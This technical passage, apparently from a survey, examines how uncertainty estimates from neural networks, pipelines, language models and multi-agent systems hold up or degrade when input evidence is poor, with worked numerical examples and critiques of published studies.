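Protection levels suit positions and angles. For labels, some researchers have turned to evidence theory. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir trained a network to output an amount of evidence e for each of K classes. The evidence becomes an opinion in subjective logic, the same form of reasoning that the self-assessing Kalman filter uses:

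s = Σ (e_k + 1)

b_k = e_k / s

u = K / s

Suppose the evidence is 12 for a cargo ship, 1 for a tanker and 0 for a fishing boat. Then s is 16, the belief in a cargo ship is 0.75 and the uncertainty u is 0.19. Sharing u equally among the classes gives a cargo ship a probability of 0.81. For a photograph of only fog, the evidence should be zero for every class, which would make u equal to 1 and each probability one third. The method needs only one run of one network, so it takes much less computation than an ensemble.

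Nobody can label a photograph with the right amount of evidence, so the training data contain only the correct class. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that such training does not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Suppose ten training photographs look identical to the network, and seven show cargo ships and three show tankers. With two classes, counting the photographs gives u = 2/12 = 0.17. With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions, counting gives u = 0.0002. But the network's total loss on the larger set is 1,000 times its loss on the smaller one, so the same output minimises both. The network's u therefore depends on the form of the loss and on a penalty that the engineer chooses, and hardly on the amount of evidence.

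The version for numerical estimates has a related flaw, which Nis Meinert, Jakob Gawlikowski and Alexander Lavin described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2023). The network outputs four numbers, but how well it fits the data depends on only three combinations of them. The total uncertainty may be right, but the network fits the data equally well whether half of that uncertainty is epistemic or only a tenth. An overseer needs that split to decide whether to retrain the model or take another photograph.

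Maohao Shen and colleagues concluded in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that evidential deep learning methods can work well for detecting unfamiliar inputs despite estimating uncertainty poorly. They interpret the methods as detectors of unusual inputs, and suggest that adding genuine model uncertainty would improve them but require more computation. On this interpretation, a high u is a reasonable cause to check an input again, but not a measured weight of evidence that another system could safely use in Dempster's rule.

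### Do several networks count as several sources?

The members of an ensemble all receive the same input, which limits their use as the spare measurements that RAIM needs. Each member's error has a part shared with the others, caused by what the image has lost or distorted, and a part of its own.

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a ship. On clear images, the error they share has a variance of 0.2, and each network's independent error has a variance of 0.8. Averaging the five estimates reduces only the independent error, so the average has an error variance of 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36. In haze, suppose the shared variance rises to 5 and the independent variance rises to 1. The error variance of the average is now 5 + 1/5 = 5.2, more than 14 times as high. But the disagreement between the networks reflects only their independent errors, so its variance rises only from 0.8 to 1, and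 an overseer who watched the disagreement would see little sign of the larger error.

A residual test on the five outputs also can't detect an error that moves every output equally, because the average moves with them and leaves no residual. The parallel runway is again an example, since choosing it by mistake moves all four corners together.

For classifiers, the difference affects how much an overseer can trust a report that three models agree. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model is right 90% of the time. A unanimous answer is wrong only about 0.14% of the time if the models' errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, because the second and third models then add no information.

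Different designs and training sets can make the models' own errors less alike, but they can't restore what the image has lost. Engineers can estimate how many independent sources a group is worth. If n estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

Five networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent networks. The engineers should measure the correlation on degraded inputs, because it is probably higher there. In the example, it rises from 0.2 on clear images to 0.83 in haze. If they can't measure it, covariance intersection is the safer way to combine position estimates, as long as each network's covariance is conservative.

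A different sensor is usually a better second source than a different network. Radar can detect objects through fog that blocks a camera's view, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the camera's. A later photograph from another angle also adds some new evidence, though less if the fog remains.

### Which methods transfer

| Method | What it needs | Does it transfer to neural models? | Evidence |
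|---|---|---|---|
| NIS and NEES | A predicted reading and a covariance, and for NEES the true state | Yes for a detector that feeds a tracker, but NIS can miss shared errors. Not directly for classifiers or end-to-end networks | On View-of-Delft, the filter with the best position NIS had the worst NEES (Mehrfard and colleagues) |
| KalmanNet | Training data with true states | The estimates do, but it has no covariance to check | In simulation, it was as wrong as the raw radar on corrupted returns (Ko and Shafieezadeh) |
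| Learned filters with a covariance | Training data that include the faults and conditions met in use | Partly | 91.2% coverage against a target of 95% on drone flights, and 56% to 77% against 90% on roads |
| Schur-Neural KF | Good motion and measurement models | Probably, but only simulations support it | It caught 94% of large simulated faults (Kim and colleagues) |
| Learned process noise | Realistic simulated training data and a correct R | Yes for changes in motion, not for a failing sensor | Smaller position errors on real underwater recordings (Diker and Klein) |
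| RAIM and protection levels | Spare measurements and rare, independent faults | Possibly for networks that locate several known points, once someone has measured their fault rate | Simulation without a neural network (Bruvik and colleagues), and real flights with older vision software (Li and Waslander) |
| Covariance intersection | A conservative covariance from each source | Yes for positions, if the networks' covariances are not too small | A mathematical proof that depends on that condition |
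| Discounting | A reliability figure for each source | Yes for labels, but the figure has to follow the current input quality | The arithmetic works for any source, and the reliability figure is often a judgement |
| Evidential deep learning | A network trained with a special loss | As a warning about unfamiliar inputs, not as a measure of evidence | Theoretical criticism from several groups, alongside good results on some detection tasks |
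| Ensemble members as separate sources | Errors that are largely unrelated | No, if they all receive the same degraded input | Ensembles failed to improve calibration on corrupted advertising records |

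## Passing uncertainty from one module to the next

An uncertainty figure from one module helps the overseer only if later modules use it. In many self-driving cars, a perception module detects nearby objects, a prediction module estimates where each will go, and a planning module chooses a path. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* warns that if each module discards its uncertainty, the planner treats single values as exact and overconfidence builds up along the chain. If a camera and a lidar drift even 1° out of alignment, an object 100 metres away appears 1.75 metres to one side, about half the width of a lane.

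Engineers can pass uncertainty to the next module with a formula, by repeated sampling, or by training that module to use it. With any of these methods, they have to account for modules that depend on the same input.

### Stages that share an input

Suppose three stages all work from the same scanned cargo manifest, and the scan is good with probability 0.7. Each stage is right 95% of the time on a good scan and 40% of the time on a bad one. The result is right only if all three stages are, and apart from the shared scan their errors are unrelated. Then

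P(all right) = 0.7 × 0.95³ + 0.3 × 0.40³ = 0.62

Multiplying the three stages' accuracies on good scans gives 0.95³ = 0.86, which is far too high an estimate of how often all three are right. Using each stage's average accuracy over good and bad scans, 0.785, gives 0.785³ = 0.48. That is too low, because it treats each stage as if it received a new scan. The stages share one scan, so if the first stage is right, the scan is probably good, and the second stage is right 87% of the time.

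Sharing an input has the opposite effect when the stages are meant to catch each other's mistakes. All three stages are wrong at once 6.5% of the time, but counting the scan twice, as if it were independent evidence, would give 1%.

The correct figure of 0.62 is an average over good and bad scans. The chain is right 86% of the time on good scans and 6% of the time on bad ones, so an overseer needs to know which kind of scan this result came from.

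### Error rates in a security pipeline

*Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain that repairs software. A detector flags code that seems to have a security flaw, a fixer tries to repair it, and the detector checks the result. If the detector flags a share r of the flawed samples (its recall) and the fixer repairs a share f of those, the chain repairs r × f of all the flawed samples.

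The researchers collected 2,227 recall values from 116 papers on AI detectors. The values ranged from 0.06 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.75. The researchers applied this range to AIBugHunter, a tool whose developers had evaluated its detector and fixer separately. Given 879 flawed samples, the detector would flag 756 at its published recall of 0.86, and the fixer would repair 333 of those at its published accuracy of 0.44. So even if both published figures were exact, the two together would repair 38% of the flaws. With the full range of recall, the simulated repair rate varied from 3% to 47%. Multiplying recall by the fixer's accuracy gives at most 44%, so the extra 3 points are probably random variation in the simulation.

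The chain would achieve 3% with the worst detector in the literature, so that figure is not a forecast for this one. The middle half of the published recall values, 0.62 to 0.92, would give a range of 27% to 40%. That range is still too wide for a single published figure to be a good basis for a decision.

The formulas also give the number of flaws that could remain in code that looks clean. AIBugHunter's detector would miss 123 flaws at first. The fixer would fail to repair 423 of the flagged ones, and the second check would pass about 59 of those, assuming its errors are unrelated to the first check's. The total is 182, 48% more than the detector missed at first. Mezzi and colleagues report an increase of at most 3%, apparently because they used only the lowest and highest recall. A recall between those two can produce a larger increase than either.

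In another simulation, the share of flawed code changed between testing and use. For a fixer that repairs 90% of flagged flaws, paired with a fairly good detector, the lowest repair rate fell from 63% to 45%. These figures are less convincing because, in the same simulation, a fixer that repairs only half of the flagged flaws reaches a repair rate of up to 61%.

Mezzi and colleagues did not test a running system and assumed that the fixer never damages sound code. They recommend that regulators assess uncertainty for whole systems as well as their parts. They cite guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as an example of the gap, since it sets safety and security objectives for each AI-based "(sub)system".

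### First-order propagation

For a module that outputs quantities, such as positions or times, an engineer can calculate how errors in the input affect the output. If the input x has covariance Σ_x, the covariance of the output y is approximately

Σ_y ≈ J Σ_x Jᵀ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. The Kalman filter does the same calculation with its motion model F. For a chain of three modules, J is the product of their Jacobians, J₃ J₂ J₁.

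Suppose a ship is 10 nautical miles away, with a typical error of 0.5, and is approaching at 20 knots, with a typical error of 2. It should arrive in 30 minutes. An extra mile adds 1/20 = 0.05 hours, and an extra knot saves about 10/20² = 0.025 hours. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the arrival time is

(0.05 × 0.5)² + (0.025 × 2)² = 0.0031

so the typical error is 0.056 hours, or 3.4 minutes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, they partly cancel and the typical error is 2.0 minutes. With a correlation of −0.8 it is 4.3 minutes. A handoff that includes the two typical errors but omits their correlation therefore leaves the next module unable to calculate the right figure.

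The calculation takes little computation for a network with few outputs, because the software that trains networks already computes derivatives. The input covariance can be a bigger problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its full covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries, and engineers have to simplify it.

The method fails when the module's response is far from linear over the range of likely inputs. The common ReLU activation, for example, outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) gives its derivative as zero for a negative input. If a unit's input has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, the formula therefore gives an output variance of zero. But the input is positive 31% of the time, so the actual output variance is 0.17.

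The leaky ReLU, which *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) linearises, keeps a small slope for negative inputs. With a slope of 0.1, the formula gives a variance of 0.01 for this unit, still well below the actual 0.20. For whole networks the approximation can work much better. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) recalls earlier results in which it was particularly effective with leaky ReLUs, and extends it to errors in the network's own parameters θ. If those errors are unrelated to the input errors, the covariance becomes

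Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

In a model that takes its own output as its next input, the same parameter errors affect every step. After the first step, the two kinds of error are therefore related, so this simple sum is no longer right.

Engineers can avoid the straight-line approximation by calculating the mean and variance of each layer's output from those of its input. According to *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019), this method becomes less accurate in deep networks because each layer adds to the error. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact results for one basic type of network.

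### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo propagation replaces the formula with many runs of the module. The engineer draws a possible input from the distribution of measurement errors, runs the module on it, and repeats this until the outputs show how much the result varies. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) recommends it for nonlinear models, inputs with unusual distributions, and correlations that are hard to handle with formulas.

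*Polarized Target Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Measurements with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a network that removes noise from measured spectra. The method generates 500 versions of a spectrum from the known measurement errors, including any correlations between neighbouring points, and runs the network on each. Each cleaned spectrum can then go through the next model, which estimates the polarisation of the target. Using the same 500 draws throughout also accounts for shared inputs, because a bad draw affects every stage. If each stage drew its own noise, the calculation would repeat the mistake that gave 0.48 for the scanned manifest.

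Random sampling can require many runs. With 500 draws, the estimate of the typical error is accurate to about 3%, and halving that margin takes four times as many draws. Rare events need far more. If one input in 10,000 leads to a dangerous output, there is a 95% chance that 500 draws will include no such input, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes a million draws. The unscented transform, which uses a few carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones, needs 2d + 1 runs for d input values, so six values need only 13 runs but the colour image needs more than 300,000.

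The Jacobian and sampling both measure how much the output changes when the input changes, not how wrong it is. A network that returned the same typical spectrum for every input would have a Jacobian of zero and no Monte Carlo spread, but its answers would often be wrong. The spectrum paper therefore limits its result to the stated input errors and the fixed network. Low sensitivity can be a good sign, though. In *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy* (2021), the Jacobian showed that a network for estimating distances responded only to input changes that affected the important peaks.

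The input distribution also has to be right, as does the measurement noise covariance R in a Kalman filter. Classifiers fit the standard theory less well because the measurement community's main reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, covers quantities. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that the guide does not address classification. An engineer can still sample inputs and count how often the label changes, but a label such as "cargo ship" has no covariance to pass to the next module.

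### Training the next model to use the uncertainty

The other approach is to give the downstream model the uncertainty as an extra input and let the model learn how to use it. *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions* (Douglas, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a chain of networks that reconstructs collisions between neutrinos and argon atoms. The particles from a collision leave broken trails in the detector, and the early networks group the signals into fragments. The network under test then predicts which fragments belong to the same shower of particles and which fragment is the start of each shower.

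The researchers used simulated showers and added noise to each feature of the fragments, such as position. The typical size of the noise was between 10% and 30% of the true value. The "informed" networks received the noisy values and the size of the noise. The "blind" networks had the same structure and received the same noisy values, but with a constant in place of the noise size. The table shows averages over 50 networks of each kind. Entropy is lower when a network's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

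| Task and network | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking fragments, blind | 84.6% | 0.0135 | 0.482 |
| Linking fragments, informed | 86.4% | 0.0161 | 0.437 |
| Finding the first fragment, blind | 92.3% | 0.0109 | 0.275 |
| Finding the first fragment, informed | 92.8% | 0.0117 | 0.256 |

The informed networks made about 12% fewer errors in linking fragments and 6% fewer in finding the first one. They gave more decisive probabilities, and their calibration was no better but not clearly worse. This makes sense because a blind network can learn the average noise level and be calibrated overall, but it can't distinguish a case with 10% noise from one with 30%.

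Real chains would probably benefit less. The informed networks received the exact size of the noise, which an upstream model would have to estimate. The noise size also contained a hint about the answer, because the researchers set it as a share of the true value. If the noise size is 20, for example, the true value must be between 67 and 200, whatever the noisy reading is.

Once trained, such a network needs only one run per case. Training takes more work because it requires examples with realistic uncertainty figures. The network also learns to interpret those figures for one particular upstream model. If engineers replace that model with one that reports half as much uncertainty for the same errors, the downstream network will rely too heavily on bad inputs until they retrain it.

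### Uncertainty in a driving chain

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that predict the movements of other road users. HAICU takes the perception module's class probabilities as an input, for example 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. Trajectron++ has nearly the same design but does not use these probabilities. Both models pass their predictions to the same planner, which keeps the car out of a region around each predicted position. The region is larger when the predicted covariance is larger.

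In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, the chain with HAICU had an overall driving score of 0.79 when planning 8 seconds ahead, compared with 0.55 for Trajectron++. At 3 seconds the scores were 0.72 and 0.64, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Simply predicting that everyone would keep going at the same speed scored 0.72 and 0.70.

These results are weaker evidence for passing on uncertainty than they seem. The simulation's data had no class probabilities for HAICU to use, so any benefit must have come from its earlier training on data that did have them. Shah and colleagues describe HAICU as better calibrated because its predicted distributions fit the actual movements better, but its expected calibration error was the same as Trajectron++'s at 8 seconds and slightly higher at 3 seconds.

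They also multiplied HAICU's covariances by a constant before passing them to the planner. Dividing by three gave a score of 0.77, leaving them unchanged gave 0.73, and multiplying by five gave 0.64. With smaller covariances, the car made more progress but came closer to collisions. So overstating uncertainty has a drawback too, even though fusion engineers usually consider it the safer mistake.

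The choice of upstream uncertainty score also matters. Wang, Wang and Yue (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation from sensor data to deep learning models in autonomous driving*, found that sensor noise increased measured uncertainty and worsened the driving models' performance. Uncertainty estimates from dropout correlated more closely with safety than those from ensembles and required less computation, although ensembles had done better on corrupted images in the 2019 comparison. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes an end-to-end driving system that combines perception uncertainty with recognised road features in a map of where the car can drive.

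### From a system requirement to a module requirement

How good does a module's uncertainty figure have to be? Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, start from a requirement on the whole system:

P(C > c) < α

C is the cost of the system's output, such as how close the car comes to another vehicle. The probability that C exceeds a limit c must be below α. They then split this probability by situation:

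Σ_z Σ_l P(C > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α

Here z is the type of scene, and l describes how the module's uncertainty relates to its actual error. Engineers estimate P(z) and P(C > c | l, z) from data, where the second term measures how well the downstream modules cope with a given l. This leaves a limit on P(l | z), which is the requirement on the module.

For example, suppose the system may fail in at most 5% of cases. The downstream modules fail in 2% of cases when the detector is well calibrated and 20% when it is badly calibrated. If q is the share of badly calibrated cases, then

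0.02 (1 − q) + 0.20 q < 0.05

so q must be below 17%. If better downstream software reduced the 20% to 8%, q could be as high as 50%.

Deglurkar and colleagues compared trackers in a system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway. A detector gives each object in the camera images a confidence score, and a tracker combines the detections over time. The Naive tracker converts each score directly into odds, while the Regression and Histogram trackers use the average and variance of recent scores. As the detector's calibration error rose, failures increased most sharply with the Naive tracker, so it needs a better-calibrated detector than the other two.

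They also brightened and darkened the images and measured the share of the tested range in which each tracker's average error stayed acceptable. The rates in the table are relative to the number of real objects.

| Tracker | Misses, normal images | Range with acceptable misses | False positives, normal images | Range with acceptable false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores | 0.217 | 93% | 0.048 | 80% |
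| Naive | 0.286 | 22% | 0.032 | 0% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 77% | 0.075 | 56% |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 82% | 0.079 | 17% |

The tracker that ignored the scores was the most robust on both measures but the least robust on position accuracy. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that changes in brightness made the detector miss real objects or report false ones, which no tracker could do much to correct. The Naive tracker's 0% is odd because its false positive rate on normal images was well below the limit of 0.11. This may be because the method counts a brightness level only if the level passes with 90% confidence.

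Their second case was a driving system that used Trajectron++. One planner kept farther from other vehicles when the prediction was uncertain. They tried it with two uncertainty measures, one for how spread out the most likely path was and one for how unclear the choice between manoeuvres was. Compared with using no uncertainty, the first measure improved overall driving, while the second made it worse but kept the car farther from others. The average differences in distance were small, apparently a few centimetres. Another planner, which responded to uncertainty by staying in its lane, improved overall driving but made safety worse with both measures.

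Deglurkar and colleagues argue from results like these that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through how downstream modules use it. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) similarly judges uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. If a car would take the same path past a bin or a postbox on the pavement, it gains nothing by slowing down to find out which one is there.

The argument is convincing for choosing between designs, but less so as a definition. A score tuned to one planner may mislead the next, whereas a calibrated 80% means the same thing to any planner or person who receives it. The derived requirement is similarly limited because its estimates assume a fixed downstream system and representative data. Engineers would have to repeat the analysis after replacing the planner, or if fog became more common than in the original data. If the next stage is a person,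 they would also need data on how that person responds to the score. The analysis also doesn't account for how each decision affects later inputs.

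## Confidence in language models and agents when evidence is poor

A language model in a decision chain passes on text, which has no covariance to indicate uncertainty. Engineers can still get a confidence figure from the model in several ways, and researchers have tested some of these by deliberately removing evidence.

### Ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. These probabilities are the most direct signal of the model's confidence. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but that makes every long answer look doubtful, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. For a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the option letters. A high token probability means the model is likely to produce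 that wording or letter, which isn't quite the same as the answer being likely to be true.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is available even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and a model may reuse a few round values such as 0.7 and 0.9.

Measuring agreement between samples requires asking the model the same question several times. Suppose a user asks ten times what a ship is carrying, and the model answers "machine parts" six times, "parts for machines" three times and "grain" once. Entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out, is 0.90 over the three wordings. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so the split becomes nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.33. Like the members of an ensemble, all the samples depend on one input, so a forged manifest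 could produce ten identical wrong answers.

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer is right. The probe uses the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. To train it, researchers need access to these activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### Masking the object in question

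In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 176 questions about photographs. Each question was about a property of one object, such as its colour or material. The object was fully visible at first, then a grey rectangle covered a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of its area.

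On average, confidence fell when relevant evidence was hidden. Accuracy dropped from 0.642 with the object visible to 0.358 with it fully covered. The average log-probability of the answer tokens dropped from −0.318 to −0.570, equivalent to a typical token probability falling from 0.73 to 0.57. A rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the picture lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points and hardly changed average confidence.

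Confidence was much less orderly on individual questions. It rose at some step in 162 of the 176 sequences, even though each step hid more of the object. This count includes rises of any size, and with four steps per sequence, coin flips would produce at least one rise in 94% of sequences, compared with the 92% observed. Rises were more common when the rectangle covered something irrelevant (53% of steps, compared with 43% for the relevant object), because confidence was fluctuating around a constant level. The result is better evidence of noise than of confidence increasing as more of the object is hidden. The noise is still a problem for an overseer, because a small difference between two confidence scores is a poor guide to which answer had better evidence.

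Muhamath also trained probes on the model's activations and token probabilities. One version had an extra penalty whenever its score failed to drop by a small margin after more masking. With the penalty, the score rose at 30.3% of steps instead of 33.0%, and at 40.2% instead of 44.9% on blurred objects, which were absent from the training data. The score therefore followed the amount of evidence more consistently, but both probes were still worse than plain token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is guessing), while both probes scored below 0.68.

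### Fewer frames from a video

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with six. Average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In separate runs where the model gave only the letter of its answer, the average probability of that letter rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks the information to answer.

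The data don't fully support this conclusion. Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points in the runs with stated confidence and 1.1 points in the runs with letters, presumably because a few frames are enough to answer many of the questions. Confidence should track the chance of being right, and that chance hardly changed. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71, the error rate was 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six.

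A harder test in the same study gives somewhat better evidence of overconfidence. With frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy in the letter runs fell by 5.1 points and the average letter probability fell by 1.0. With frames from only the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the letter probability did not fall. The accuracy drops amount to 11 to 15 questions, so the size of the gap between the changes in accuracy and probability is uncertain.

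### Two clinical studies that seem to disagree

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 short patient descriptions and asked GPT-4.1 nano whether each patient had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some left out facts such as test results or a relative's account. Each went to the model with three versions of the prompt. Leaving aside the cases that were ambiguous by design, there were 36 trials of each kind:

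| Description | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Facts missing | 94% | 73% |
| Signs in conflict | 86% | 78% |

Confidence fell when facts were missing. It fell less when signs conflicted, though conflict caused more errors. After adjusting for how strongly each description pointed to one diagnosis, Nazzal found that confidence dropped 4.8 points when facts were missing and hardly changed when signs conflicted. All five errors on conflicting descriptions occurred in moderately strong Alzheimer cases, where accuracy was 44% and confidence was 73%. This suggests a problem, but the group of three patients, each tested three times, is too small to measure it reliably.

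Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models on 500 medical exam questions. In one test, they added warnings to the prompt, the strongest saying that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.895, and GPT-5's from 0.809 to 0.798. In the other test, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose that option in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5's average confidence dropped to 0.69 in this test, but Mistral-7B's rose from 0.987 to 0.998.

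The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only Nazzal removed facts about the patient. The warnings changed no facts, and accuracy stayed about the same (GPT-4o's rose from 78% to 80%), so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much. Removing the right option also left the question itself intact. The answer was missing from the list, so "none of these" would have been a fairer option than "insufficient information". High confidence in wrong options is still a real failure, but it shows how models handle a badly posed question rather than how they respond to an incomplete patient file.

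The second study also shows that two measures of one model's confidence can give an overseer opposite impressions. With the right option removed, LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged about 0.97, while the probability it gave its chosen letter averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of an even spread over four options.

None of the four studies tested agreement between samples, and most of the models were small or are now old. The newest model Nazzal tested, GPT-5.5, made no errors on the unambiguous cases. Its stated confidence averaged 79% and still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence.

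### How a handoff drops the doubt

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results. Each step depends on text from earlier steps, and that text usually includes conclusions but not how likely they are to be correct.

Suppose a model reads a blurred manifest and gives "machine parts" a probability of 0.55, "weapons parts" 0.40 and "grain" 0.05. It then writes, "The cargo is machine parts." The next model receives this sentence, looks up the customs code for machine parts, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the code it finds. The chance that both steps are right is about 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, but the only figure left at the end is 0.95. Something similar may have happened with the report about the Chinese ship.

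### UProp and inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into a part that arises at the current step and a part inherited from earlier ones. For a task x and decisions y₁, y₂ and so on, the uncertainty at step t is

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁ … y_(t−1), x) + Σ I(y_t ; y_i | y_(i+1) … y_(t−1), x)

H is entropy, and the first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once all earlier decisions are fixed. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. The sum runs over all earlier steps.

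Suppose a model is equally likely to read a smudged word as "weapons" or "wagons". It recommends an inspection 90% of the time after reading "weapons" and 10% of the time after reading "wagons". Given either reading, the entropy of its recommendation is 0.33. Across both readings, the chance that it recommends an inspection is 50%, and the entropy is 0.69. The additional 0.36 comes from uncertainty about the word, so examining only the last step would not reveal it.

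Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every combination of decisions, so UProp estimates it. It runs the task ten times, sampling ten possible decisions at each step and continuing each run from one of them. The estimate is based on how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ from the decisions taken. A step passes on little uncertainty if its alternatives are nearly the same as the decision taken.

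This shortcut has drawbacks. The estimate compares decisions by the similarity of their text, so "the cargo is legal" and "the cargo is illegal" would count as similar. It also doesn't check whether the alternatives would have changed the later step. A five-step task needs about 500 sampled decisions. Most importantly for input quality, UProp assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations. If a search tool returns an outdated page every time, the runs may all agree, and UProp has no term for the fault.

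Duan and colleagues tested five models on AgentBench-OS, a set of tasks on a Linux computer, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several searches. They used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separated right from wrong results. On AgentBench-OS, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline, which averaged predictive entropy (computed from the probabilities of sampled answers) over the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Dropping the inherited part lowered AUROC on AgentBench-OS by 0.04 to 0.07, so that part contributed, but UProp's gain over the simpler method was modest.

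### Following uncertainty through a graph

Several agents often work on one task, and an agent may receive messages from more than one other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat each message as a point in a graph, with arrows to the messages that depend on it. The probability that a message is wrong is

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π (1 − α_p r_p)

Here u is the agent's own uncertainty, r_p is the probability that an incoming message p is wrong, and α_p is the probability that the agent accepts that message if it is wrong. The product runs over all incoming messages. In practice, the agent itself reports how much it accepted each message.

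In one test case, a question asked how many hours each of four painters had worked if they painted for three-eighths of a day, every day, for three weeks. The right answer is 189. Two agents divided by four and got 47.25, while a third got 189. A summarising agent accepted the wrong messages at 0.9 and the right one at 0.3. Its own uncertainty was only 0.10, but the agents' uncertainties of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05 give

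r = 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.469

The higher figure gives an overseer a reason to check the answer, which was indeed wrong.

The formula treats the risks as independent. If an agent with an uncertainty of 0.10 fully accepts one message that has a 20% chance of being wrong, its total uncertainty is 0.28. If it accepts three such messages, the total is 0.54, even if all three contain the same claim. Agreement between independent sources should lower the uncertainty, but the formula never counts agreement as support. This error is the opposite of double counting in sensor fusion.

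Liu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, medical questions and programming, with agents in three arrangements. For final answers, the median relative gain in AUROC over the last agent's own uncertainty was 7.3%. For a chain of Qwen3-8B agents answering medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791, but in a few settings it fell. Assuming that agents fully accepted every message lowered AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the benefit came from including the other agents' uncertainty. The tests measured how well the scores ranked answers, so they don't show that an answer with a score of 0.469 is wrong 47% of the time.

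*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents RUPA, which builds a graph of a single agent's run. The nodes are instructions, reasoning steps, tool calls and tool results. Each arrow between them has a type, such as one step repeating another or responding to an error, and each type has a set strength, such as 0.95 for repetition and 0.35 for simple succession. The strength falls by a fifth for each further step back, so the arrow from a repeated action three steps ago has a strength of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61, while a simple succession arrow from the previous step has 0.35. RUPA adds the uncertainty that arrives along these arrows to the uncertainty of the current step.

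Unlike UProp, RUPA also assigns uncertainty to what the tools return. A failed call, an empty result or a conflict with earlier results raises that uncertainty. These are signs of poor input, but an old or forged document that looks normal would not trigger any of them. In a test with the model MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the graph's arrows with random ones lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, which suggests that the graph's structure matters.

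### What a single score leaves out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LProp* that adding a confidence score to a handoff, as in "machine parts, 60% confident", is not enough to preserve uncertainty between stages, because the next stage may have to revise the answer and a score doesn't include the alternatives.

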